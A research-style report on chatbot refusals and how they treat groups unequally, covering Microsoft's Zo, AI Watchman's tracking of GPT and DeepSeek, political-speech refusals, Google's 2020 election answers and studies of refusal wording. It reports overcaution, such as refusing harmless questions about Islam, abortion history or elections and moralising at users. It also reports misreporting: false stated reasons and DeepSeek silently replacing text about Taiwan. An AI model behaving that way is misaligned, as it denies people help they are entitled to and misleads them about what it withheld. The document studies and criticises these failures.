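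These disparities are also especially hard for users to notice. A teacher can check how a chatbot treats Eid by asking about Easter, but to find out whether it refused because the teacher is Muslim, they would have to start again without any trace of that identity, or pretend to be someone else. If the second attempt succeeded, the teacher would have some reason to suspect the chatbot, though one comparison could easily be chance. They would also have a reason to hide their identity in future. *Dialect vs Demographics* warns that people from marginalised groups could have to conceal who they are to get the service that others receive.

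## What deployed chatbots have declined to discuss

The audits described so far mostly tested models under controlled conditions. Journalists and researchers have also recorded what chatbots declined to discuss once the public was using them. These records can show that a chatbot refused, and sometimes when the refusals started or stopped. They rarely show why, because the company that runs the chatbot holds most of that evidence.

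### Microsoft's Zo

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Trolls flooded it with racist slurs and slogans, and a "repeat after me" function let them dictate its posts. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, as Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* recounts. A few months later the company launched Zo, which imitated a teenage girl and ran on Messenger, Kik and other services until 2019.

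The Quartz writer chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year, until July 2018. When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion, or complained about having to talk politics. Mentions of Jews, Arabs, the Middle East and well-known American politicians set off similar replies regardless of context. If the user persisted, Zo left the conversation, once with the words "like im better than u bye".

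The two messages about bullying differ almost only in the phrase "for being Muslim", so that phrase almost certainly caused the difference in Zo's replies. The messages do not show whether Zo reacted to the subject or to the user, since the phrase both names a religion and identifies the writer as a member of it. Zo probably reacted to the subject, because it seems to have reacted to trigger words in any context, though a Muslim teenager who wrote the same message would have had little reason to care about the distinction.

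Zo's stated reason, that it avoided religion, was also untrue. When the writer mentioned having church on Sunday, Zo answered casually that it had to go to work afterwards, but when the writer said that a song had played at their bar mitzvah, Zo brushed the remark off. The two messages are not closely matched, and one remark about church does not show that Zo would discuss Christianity at length. Still, a user who saw both replies could reasonably conclude that Zo objected to particular religions.

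Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation, but declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" triggered a negative reply. Quartz noticed that trolls had used nearly all the blocked subjects against Tay. If that was why Microsoft blocked them, it was trying to prevent abuse of Jews and Muslims by having Zo refuse to talk to them about their lives. Shortly after Quartz contacted the company, Zo began to respond more mildly to a few terms. When someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, it tried to change the subject before eventually leaving the conversation. The timing suggests that Microsoft could adjust the triggers quickly once someone complained.

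Zo still gave offence despite avoiding sensitive topics. In 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was "very violent". A filter that reacts to what users type does little to stop the chatbot from producing offensive statements.

The Quartz article is good evidence of how Zo behaved towards one persistent tester. Its example of a girl who tells Zo she is being bullied for wearing a hijab is hypothetical, and the article doesn't report on any real user in that position, so the effect on Zo's audience is unknown.

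### Why blocklists remove identities along with abuse

After Microsoft's chatbot Tay, many developers thought the company's mistake had been to release it without a blocklist. In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) argued that blocklists were a poor answer. Their example is wordfilter, a public blocklist for Twitter bots, which discards a post if any part of it matches an entry. One entry, a slur for Pakistani people, is also the first four letters of "Pakistan". The list's creator, Darius Kazemi, accepted the loss of a few words such as "Pakistan" and "homogenous" to catch more abuse.

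Schlesinger and colleagues point out that when a filter blocks every word containing a listed fragment, losing "Pakistan" removes a country and its diaspora from the conversation, which is more serious than losing an adjective like "homogenous." Slurs often resemble the ordinary names of the groups they target, so these mistakes affect some people more than others. A more cautious list, with shorter fragments and more entries, blocks more abuse but also more of those names. That may be a sensible trade-off for a bot that posts jokes.

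Blocklists also miss insults that contain no forbidden word. Schlesinger and colleagues told Zo that they loved A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music. When they later asked what Zo thought of the 
group, it answered "Choctaw", the name of a Native American people. The researchers suspect that Zo had linked the band's name to indigenous peoples and named one at random. A blocklist could not sensibly have caught this, because "Choctaw" is offensive only as an answer to that question.

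They made three main proposals:

- **Better data.** Developers should pay people to build collections of conversations about race, including its history, its place in family life and the music and books of different communities. Zo recognised many white male electronic acts but struggled with the names of many black hip-hop artists.
- **More context.** Chatbots should specialise, and pass a conversation to another bot when it moves beyond what they can handle.
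- **Adjustable models.** Developers should be able to correct what a neural network has learned, since being able to see a harmful association is of limited use if nobody can change it.

Schlesinger and colleagues did not build or test their proposals. Language models now partly meet the first and third, since they learn from far more text and developers routinely adjust them through further training. A current model would easily understand the message about being bullied. But Xue and colleagues' experiments show that safety training can create its own triggers for refusal, so a model that understands the message may still refuse to answer it.

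### Tracking refusals over time

Nobody can repeat the Quartz test today because Zo no longer exists. Tests of current chatbots are also hard to repeat because companies keep changing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that researchers typically cannot recover past answers, so they cannot study afterwards how those answers affected voting, for example. It recommends systems that ask chatbots the same questions every day or week and save the replies.

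Dai and colleagues built a system of this kind, AI Watchman, for their test of whether models will repeat Wikipedia articles. It gave 3,121 articles to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek every two weeks, and to OpenAI's moderation classifier every week. The researchers used the same version of each article throughout, so an edit on Wikipedia could not cause a new refusal.

Refusals fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, as OpenAI had announced, but the fall probably overstates how much more text users received. GPT-5 was the model most likely to offer a version with passages removed, and the researchers did not count replies that altered an article without saying so. GPT-5 also declined to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype" because it contained derogatory stereotypes, and gave a neutral summary instead. The summary might help a student writing about prejudice, but it would not show them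 what the stereotypes were.

**Israel.** Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation classifier showed an increase. Dai and colleagues speculate that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure during the war in Gaza, or trying out a policy on one model first. The increase is less certain than the percentages imply, since with about ten articles per topic it amounts to roughly four more refusals. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent model, refusing 173 of the articles on some occasions but not others. Among 421 topics, the refusal rates of a few would probably jump by chance.

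**Abortion.** The evidence for a change on abortion is stronger. In the results dated 2 September, GPT-5 refused two articles it had previously repeated, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", saying they contained dangerous procedural details or medical instructions. That raised its refusal rate for the category from 0% to 20%. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%.

Dai and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 several articles 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times, but never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. The clearest sign of a change was that it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, after not refusing it in the earlier runs. If GPT-4.1 had been refusing that article at the same rate all summer, the chance of even three attempts in a row succeeding would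 have been less than 2%, so it had almost certainly become more restrictive.

Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September that allowed private individuals to sue distributors of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues raise a possible connection between the bill and GPT-5's refusals but say they can only speculate, since OpenAI announced no change of policy. The timing only weakly supports a connection. Each run took about ten days and AI Watchman dated the answers by when the run finished, so GPT-5 may have begun refusing the articles in late August. Legislators were already debating the bill by then, but many other things under debate could also have prompted an update.

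**Religion.** Dai and colleagues also combined results for the GPT models and the moderation classifier to approximate what ChatGPT users would see. On this measure, religious traditions was among the three categories blocked most often, and the most blocked topics within it were Islam, Muslim Americans and Judaism. Proebsting and colleagues found similarly unequal treatment of non-Christian text in moderation services.

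The systems may have reacted to violent content in the articles on Islam and Judaism rather than to the names of those religions. Violence was the classifier's reason for flagging 81.5% of the articles it flagged, and the category was broad enough to include an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Articles on Islam and Judaism may mention war, terrorism or persecution more often than articles on other faiths.

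AI Watchman asks chatbots to copy out encyclopedia articles, which few people do, and this is its main weakness as a guide to ordinary use. A model might refuse to repeat the article "Medical abortion" and still answer a woman's question about the pills, or the reverse. The system also tries each article only once per run, which is not enough to measure random variation. A year of weekly runs would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300, and repeating every request often enough to measure that variation could multiply the cost a hundredfold.

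### DeepSeek and subjects sensitive in China

AI Watchman includes 20 topics that other researchers had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese internet, such as freedom of speech, the one-child policy, religion in China, and the persecution of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. DeepSeek's refusal rate on these topics was 31.4% in English and 30.5% in Chinese, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was only about 2.5%, so these 20 topics probably accounted for more than half of its refusals.

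DeepSeek was also very consistent, changing its answer on only seven articles in English and three in Chinese. Many of its refusals were an error message, "Content Exists Risk", rather than a reply in ordinary language. Both details suggest a fixed filter more than a trigger the model had learned by accident. Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and Dai and colleagues say many of the refusals can be understood as compliance with that law. This explanation is much better supported than the ones they offer for GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel, but it still rests on the pattern of refusals rather than any record of DeepSeek's decisions.

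A chatbot can stop refusing without giving users what they asked for. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia text about Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, but repeated it in Russian. By April, instead of refusing in English, it replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". DeepSeek had improved by a simple count of refusals, but a user who had not read the original article could have been worse off than in February, when it was at least clear that something was missing.

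Models from outside China also handle such subjects unevenly. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising governments and leaders in ten jurisdictions. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the models refused 34% of requests about the five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about the five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The figures below cover eight of the models, and each percentage is based on up to 200 requests.

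| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro had gaps about as large as DeepSeek's, so Chinese regulation cannot be the whole explanation. The two Gemini models behaved quite differently, so models from the same company did not always follow a single policy. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, although it does not enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The gap between Taiwan and the other permissive jurisdictions was widest for two Claude models, which may have learned from their training text to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject. The Oversight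 Board says that it cannot determine the causes of any of these differences.

Some models gave false reasons, much as Zo had. When asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, they said they did not criticise named leaders, but they then wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles. Others warned that protest materials could put people at risk. That is a reasonable worry in Thailand, but the warning does not help a Thai exile in Sydney who wants a flyer for a legal demonstration.

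These refusals concern governments, so they do not carry stigma in the same way as a refusal to discuss Islam. If anything, they shield the powerful, but people whose own government mistreats them, some of whom belong to persecuted minorities, get worse service. The Board tested the underlying models in English with the cloud companies' extra filters switched off, so users of the finished chatbots may have seen different refusal rates.

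### Elections and political figures

In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many election-related questions, first in the US and India, "out of an abundance of caution" (Field, *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*). Google later applied restrictions to other products, including the AI summaries in its search engine. Around the US election that November, Gemini told users, "I can’t help with responses on elections and political figures right now" (Fortune, 2024).

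Some chatbots have declined to state even settled election results. In 2024, The Decoder found that neither Google's Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would say who had won the 2020 US presidential election. Google said that Gemini avoided election results worldwide, which made its refusal hard to interpret as support for one side.

Copilot was less consistent. In a test on 13 September 2024, preserved by San Diego State University, it said there was no evidence that anyone had stolen the 2020 election from Trump. Around the November vote it was again declining election questions and referring users elsewhere, according to *Voter's Helper*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

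By the 2026 midterms, the largest chatbots had become more willing to answer questions about elections. Google announced in September that Gemini and its AI search features would help people find polling places, registration deadlines and live results (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar service in ChatGPT. However, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

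The change had not gone smoothly. States United's *AI and Elections* found that from about 2 February 2026, Google's AI replaced written answers with bare lists of links, and seemed to do so more often for election questions than for others. Google had a more conspicuous failure a week before the midterms.

On 27 October, a Bluesky user posted a screenshot in which AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, would not say who won the 2020 US presidential election. The next day, the writer Charles C. Mann asked it about 2020 and 2024, about a minute apart, in questions that were "identical except for a single digit". Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, reported that it named Trump as the 2024 winner but sent Mann to official records for 2020. Others found that it also named Trump as the 2016 winner. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't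 Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, asked both of Google's chatbots who won in 2020, and only the Gemini app named Joe Biden.

Some users immediately saw a political motive, because Trump has long claimed that the 2020 election was rigged. The writer Zeke Hausfather stated as fact that Google had "specifically prevented" its AI from naming the winner. Gemini had also withheld the winner's name in 2024, but as part of a general ban. AI Mode answered questions about the elections Trump had won, so its failure to answer about the one he lost looked deliberate. Narrowing a general ban can make the remaining refusals look more pointed, even if there are far fewer of them.

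Google blamed a "technical gap". It said that its systems check election answers against news reports or Associated Press data for recent elections and historical records for older ones, and that the check had failed for 2020 and for Senate races in 2022. The fault disappeared by the evening of 28 October, according to Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*

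An earlier screenshot supports Google's account. Minutes before posting the first screenshot about 2020, the same Bluesky user posted one in which AI Mode would not say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. Murkowski last ran in 2022, so a gap in the records for that year could explain the refusal, while a wish to please Trump would not obviously explain it. The user also posted this screenshot before Google gave its explanation.

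AI Mode did name Biden when journalists connected through Canada, France, Russia or Taiwan, which is harder to explain. Google may run the check only for users in the United States, but it did not address this. Molloy thought the check had most likely broken and the system had fallen back on telling people to look up the answer themselves, but added that nobody outside Google could tell whether this was a glitch or a decision.

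## The wording of refusals and how users receive them

Microsoft's Zo ended some conversations about religion with an insult, while Google's AI Mode politely sent users to official records. Neither chatbot gave an answer, but users probably came away with different ideas of what the makers thought of them. Some researchers have begun to classify how chatbots word their refusals, and others have asked users how they react to different wordings.

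### The reasons chatbots give

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026) gives the most detailed classification, describing each reply in three layers. The first is the action, or whether the model carried out all, part or none of the request. The second is the reason the model gave for not carrying it out. The third is the phrasing, including whether the model declined outright or left the user to infer the refusal, and any apologies, criticisms or offers it added.

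The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Qwen. About two thirds of the prompts came from a standard safety test and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.5 then sorted the 3,200 replies. It chose the same reason as human labellers for 72 of the 77 refusals they had also labelled.

The models declined 77% of the requests in words. A safety filter blocked another 2% and returned an error, so there was no wording to analyse. The table shows how often the models gave each kind of reason, with an invented refusal of each kind to the teacher who wants an Eid assembly.

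| Reason given | Share of refusals | Example | Who takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 70% | "An assembly about Eid could be divisive, so I won't write one." | The teacher, for asking for something harmful |
| None | 23% | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Nobody in particular, so the teacher has to guess |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow me to plan religious events." | The company that wrote the guidelines |
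| Inability | 1% | "I don't know enough about Eid to plan this well." | The chatbot |

A reply can blame the teacher, pass judgment on Muslims, or do both. The ethical refusal in the table does both by calling an Eid assembly divisive. A policy refusal does not blame the teacher, but what it implies about Muslims depends on the rule it cites. "My guidelines don't allow me to plan religious events" treats all faiths alike. "My guidelines don't allow me to discuss Islam" would tell the teacher that a company had made a rule against one religion, which is arguably worse for Muslims than a refusal with no reason.

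A lack of knowledge seems the least insulting reason for a chatbot to give when it refuses, provided that the reason is true. A developer that had blocked the topic of Eid to avoid complaints could program its chatbot to claim that it didn't know enough. That reply would spare the teacher's feelings but hide the rule, much as GPT-4.1 said that Wikipedia articles were too long to repeat when it was able to repeat them.

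Models differed widely in the reasons they gave for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and the two Llama 3.1 models usually gave none either. Those three models date from 2024 and often used a stock reply, so the preference for ethical reasons may be fairly recent.

Because every prompt in the study was harmful, many of the ethical reasons were fair. Someone who asks where to stab a person can hardly object if a chatbot calls the request dangerous. The study therefore does not show how often models give ethical reasons when they refuse harmless requests. They might do so often, since a model that refuses a harmless request for safety reasons has presumably mistaken it for a harmful one. The reason then amounts to an accusation, as when Llama 2 refused to suggest activities for Mohammed's children because the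 activities might promote violence.

### Criticism, apology and concern

People usually soften a refusal to help the other person save face. The models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* seldom did. They declined outright in 90% of refusals, never hedged, and explained themselves before refusing in only 3%. They often criticised the request or recommended a more proper course. They did better at practical help, proposing another topic or task in 55% of refusals and going on to supply a useful alternative in 39%.

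Zappavigna (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* by analysing the language of refusals. Chatbots tend to start by apologising, then tell users what is "important" and "not appropriate", which Zappavigna describes as regulating users' morals. An invented example for the assembly would be "I'm sorry, but it's important to respect pupils of all beliefs." Stating this uncontroversial principle implies that the teacher had forgotten it. Zappavigna studied refusals of requests that chatbots treat as unsafe, so this work does not establish how they talk to people with ordinary questions about a religion.

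Apologies are disappearing from chatbot refusals. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4%. Other signs of goodwill, such as sympathy or agreement with part of the request, did not consistently replace the apologies. The change is not universal, since Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from 2025, apologised in 61% of its refusals.

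The loss of apologies in newer models may matter less than these figures suggest. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models from early 2024, heavily criticised users' requests while apologising for refusing them. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots only echo the way people apologise, and may not be the kind of agent that can make a real apology. If they are right, the newer models have dropped wording that never expressed remorse, though users may still find the newer refusals colder.

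Expressions of concern can be more insulting than criticism. When someone asked how to paralyse a person with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classifies this as sympathy but notes that it treats the request as a symptom. That may be reasonable for a question about stabbing. But if a chatbot answered a request for an Eid assembly by recommending a helpline for people worried about extremism, it would link Islam with terrorism, even if the wording was kind.

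GPT-5.5's labels matched people's in 97% of refusals on whether the model had apologised, but in only 81% on whether it had recommended a more proper course of action. The fall in apologies is therefore well established, but the amount of subtle moralising is less certain. The overall pattern held when the researchers collected new replies from 13 of the models, using 262 prompts, about half of them new.

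### Experiments with different kinds of refusal

The classification studies cover only what chatbots write. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) ran two studies in which people judged different styles of refusal, one about a chatbot's technical limits and one about its policies. Some refusals were brief and gave no reason, some were factual, some diverted the user to something else, and some expressed an opinion. People found the brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others. They generally liked the refusals that diverted them.

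Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the user's motive also matters. They recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom judged eight replies. Before each reply, participants read a question and a motive for asking it. For example, the question might ask for classic jokes, and the participant would play either a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or someone who wanted jokes to turn against particular people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, following five strategies:

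- **Direct refusal** declines in a few words.
- **Explained refusal** declines and gives a reason.
- **Redirection** declines and offers related information.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information without the specifics, and does not mention that anything is missing.
- **Full compliance** answers the question.

Participants liked full compliance best and direct refusal least. Partial compliance came second, with less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal. The motive participants were assigned made very little difference on its own, while a reply that matched their expectations made a large one. But when Zheng and colleagues looked at motive and strategy together, participants assigned a bad motive reacted worse to a refusal than those assigned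 a good one. Real users with innocent questions might well feel more aggrieved than participants who played an innocent user for a minute in an online survey.

Partial compliance is clearly appealing for dangerous requests, and it resembles the "safe completions" that some developers now train models to give. But for harmless requests about a group, it could make unequal treatment harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues describe partial compliance as "creating an illusion of compliance". A teacher who knew little about Islam might even give a high satisfaction score to a plan for "spring celebrations" that left out Eid.

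The experiment also hinted that refusals can influence opinions. The strategy used in a reply strongly predicted what participants thought was ethically appropriate, even after Zheng and colleagues accounted for the motive. They suggest that people base their beliefs about what a chatbot should do partly on what it does. If so, a chatbot's refusal to discuss Eid might lead some people to think that chatbots shouldn't discuss it. That would be a step towards treating Eid as an improper subject, although people could believe this about chatbots without thinking less of Muslims.

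Developers may not be training chatbots to use partial compliance, the form of refusal users prefer. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which score replies during training, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. The nine chatbots in the study seldom used it.

### Choices between two replies

Experiments with prepared questions do not show how people react when a chatbot refuses something they actually wanted. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, provides some evidence because visitors to the site type their own prompts. They read replies from two models and either choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons with a classifier trained on 3,500 replies that Pasch had labelled by hand.

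| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Wins against any reply | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers won only 36% of the time because nearly a third of their comparisons ended in a tie. Even so, people chose an ethical refusal over an ordinary answer only once in 25 comparisons. They minded disclaimers much less, so the teacher might put up with a complete Eid plan with a needless warning. We can't tell from that tolerance whether the warning would affect what the teacher thought of Eid.

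Ethical refusals did worse than technical ones, and Pasch suggests that users may find them patronising. The data cannot confirm this, because the site records which reply people chose but not why. Pasch's category of ethical refusals also includes replies such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in response to a question about how to hack a computer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* would classify that as a refusal with no reason. "Ethical" refusals may therefore have done worse partly because users dislike curt refusals.

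The quality of the competing answer may also explain some of the gap. In one of Pasch's technical refusals, a model without access to live data declines to give the current price of gold. If the other model also lacked live data, its answer would have been a guess, and a sensible user might prefer the refusal. But when a model refuses on ethical grounds, the other model can often supply what the user wanted.

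Wording made some difference. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate nine percentage points higher, which is a lot when the average is 8%. Refusals that referred more closely to the content of the prompt also did slightly better. Longer refusals probably contain more explanation and more alternatives, but Pasch's measure does not separate these, so it is unclear which users valued. Length alone would be a poor guide for developers, since a longer refusal about Eid could also contain more lecturing.

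Users were also a little more forgiving when the request was clearly bad. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. For prompts flagged as hateful, they won 17% of the time, or about seven of 41. This fits the finding that people think well of someone who declines to make an unfair judgment, but the sample is small. The tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

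People who dislike refusals can switch to another chatbot. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same site to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. They found that proprietary models gave better replies than open models but refused more often. This strictness lets weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts, and they warn that imposing one moderation policy on every model could strengthen the leading companies.

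Their subject is competition, but the same process could affect groups unequally. If the strongest chatbots refused harmless questions about Islam more often than questions about Christianity, people interested in Islam would have more reason to move to a weaker model. Those who moved would get fewer refusals but worse answers. An auditor who counted only the refusals in these users' remaining conversations with the stronger chatbots would underestimate how much worse their service had become.

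### Accounts from people whom chatbots have refused

The most detailed accounts of what refusals feel like come from people who use chatbots for mental health support. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal themselves. Users rated a set of example refusals 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1, both close to neutral on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The examples came mostly from online complaints, which probably lowered both scores.

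Some users described much stronger reactions. One woman felt shame when a chatbot told her she had raised something inappropriate. A man who remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older received a notice that the chatbot couldn't give medical advice. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what the company might do with what he had told it. He had thought of the conversation as private and friendly until the refusal made it feel like surveillance.

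These reactions may be partly due to the judgment the refusals conveyed about people. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that around 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, even though models were gentler on this subject than on any other. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards people who are suicidal or self-harming. One of the professionals in Tang and colleagues' study expected someone who already felt hopeless to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

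One interview participant used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide and for emotional support. When the participant was considering how to use a prayer in a ritual, ChatGPT replied that it could not break curses, which the participant had not asked it to do. On other occasions it offered to talk about fiction instead. The reply about curses treats a religious practice as superstition, and the offer of fiction comes close to calling it make-believe. The participant found such replies "insulting" and blamed them on "Western normative frameworks".

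In this case, a participant took a refusal as a judgment on their religious practice and attributed it to the culture of the people who built the chatbot. That attribution may be wrong, because ChatGPT might have been equally awkward about a more familiar ritual, such as lighting a candle in church. The participant valued the practice both before and after the refusal, so the case is evidence of offence, not of stigma spreading to other people.

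The woman who felt shame also has a disability, and she objected to what chatbots recommended after refusing. Suggestions to take a walk or enjoy nature struck her as "ableism" because they assume the user can do so. This problem can arise even if refusals never mention disability and are no more common for disabled users, so an auditor who counted refusals or searched them for hostile remarks could easily miss it.

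She preferred the wording of Replika, a companion chatbot, which said it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". The participant who had asked about prayer wanted a chatbot to say that it could make mistakes and didn't want them to hurt anyone. Both wordings put the blame on the chatbot. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, only 1% of refusals gave inability as the reason, though its prompts were much more harmful than these conversations.

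Users' opinions can also change with experience. The same woman had come to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could at least tell when the chatbot was refusing. She called the gentle ones "camouflaged" and said they made her less sure of the rest of what it wrote. Her view conflicts with the high ratings for partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. One person's preference doesn't outweigh the ratings of 480 people, but those participants saw each strategy briefly and had not used the chatbot for long. People may like disguised refusals only until they learn to recognise them.

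Another user changed his mind in the opposite direction. He was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right. Survey respondents also expected the long-term effects of refusals to be better than the immediate ones. A satisfaction score taken seconds after a reply would miss both changes.

Other research with minority users focuses more on what they gain from chatbots than on refusals. In *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (2024), one interviewee described being full of self-doubt after coming out to friends, and asking chatbots questions such as "is it normal to be gay?" The chatbots reassured the interviewee that nothing was wrong with their identity. If a chatbot had instead declined to discuss sexual orientation, someone in that position could easily have taken the refusal as a "no".

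LGBTQ+ people nevertheless seem to use chatbots for personal advice less than others do. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) found that they were 10% less likely to have used one for advice about relationships, with a plausible range from almost no difference to about 22%. The gaps for mental health and sexual health were less certain. Participants gave three main reasons for using or avoiding chatbots: the other help available to them, privacy, and their opinion of what chatbots can do. Refusals could influence that opinion, but they were not among the main reasons given, so there is no good evidence here that they drove people away.

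Bad answers about Islam may be a more pressing complaint for Muslim users than refusals. The developers of *Ansari* (2026), an Islamic chatbot that has held 140,000 conversations, name two serious risks when people ask general-purpose chatbots about Islam: invented verses from the Qur'an or sayings of the Prophet, and answers that subtly conflict with Islamic values. The developers have a rival product to promote, but invented scripture is a real danger. A teacher who read out a false verse to Muslim pupils and their parents would wish the chatbot had refused. A developer that reduced its chatbot's refusals about Islam without checking the accuracy of the new answers could leave Muslim users worse off.

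None of these studies recruited participants by ethnicity or politics, so they offer little insight into how Black or conservative users react to refusals that seem to be about them.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of stigma

None of these experiments measured what a refusal makes people believe about the group concerned. Zheng and colleagues asked about the widest range of reactions, including frustration, hurt, helpfulness, openness and willingness to use the chatbot again, but every question was about the reply, the chatbot or the participant's own feelings. Chatbot Arena records only a choice between two replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* did not involve users and did not test whether wording affects shame or trust. The claim that chatbot refusals make people think worse of Muslims, or of any other group, therefore depends on theory and on experiments on communication between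 people.

Measuring user satisfaction is no substitute for measuring stigma, because one can change without the other. A teacher who is told "I don't know enough about Eid" may be annoyed but think no worse of Muslims. A user who already dislikes Muslims might be delighted by a refusal that calls Eid divisive, and take it as confirmation of that view. Satisfaction also concerns only the person who asked, whereas stigma depends on what other people come to believe. Some of them may see only a screenshot, as happened with Google's answers about the 2020 election.

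An experiment on stigma would have to vary how selectively a chatbot refuses. Researchers could randomly assign people to use one that plans assemblies for both Easter and Eid, one that declines both, or one that declines only Eid. They would then ask whether an Eid assembly is a proper thing to request, what the chatbot's makers think of Muslims, and what the participants themselves think of Muslims. Many people might decide that the company was prejudiced without becoming more prejudiced themselves, and some might become more sympathetic to Muslims because they thought the company had treated Muslims unfairly.

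Comparing the second and third chatbots would separate the effect of singling out Eid from the irritation of being refused. Researchers could then repeat the test with refusals that give an ethical reason, cite a policy, claim ignorance or give no reason. They would need enough Muslim participants to analyse separately, because the refusals might mainly make these participants expect rejection or hesitate to ask again, without changing what they think of Muslims.

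Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose one refusal shifted people's opinion of Muslims by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be a lot for a single reply. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,570 people per chatbot, or roughly 4,700 in all. Zheng and colleagues' experiment had 480 people. A smaller study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that refusals don't change opinions. It might be more practical to have people use one of the chatbots for several weeks, so that they saw multiple refusals among ordinary answers, and to measure their opinions before and after.

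## Rules and training for answering on sensitive subjects

Developers have to decide which subjects their chatbots will discuss, whatever effect refusals have on people's opinions of a group. Some have chosen to avoid religion, race or politics altogether, and they have better reasons for this than the behaviour of Microsoft's Zo suggests.

### The case for avoidance

A chatbot's mistake about a minority religion, such as an invented verse of the Qur'an, mainly harms the people who practise that religion. The chatbot may also repeat the mistake to thousands of teachers, few of whom would notice it. If it instead refuses to plan an Eid assembly, the teacher who asked loses perhaps an hour.

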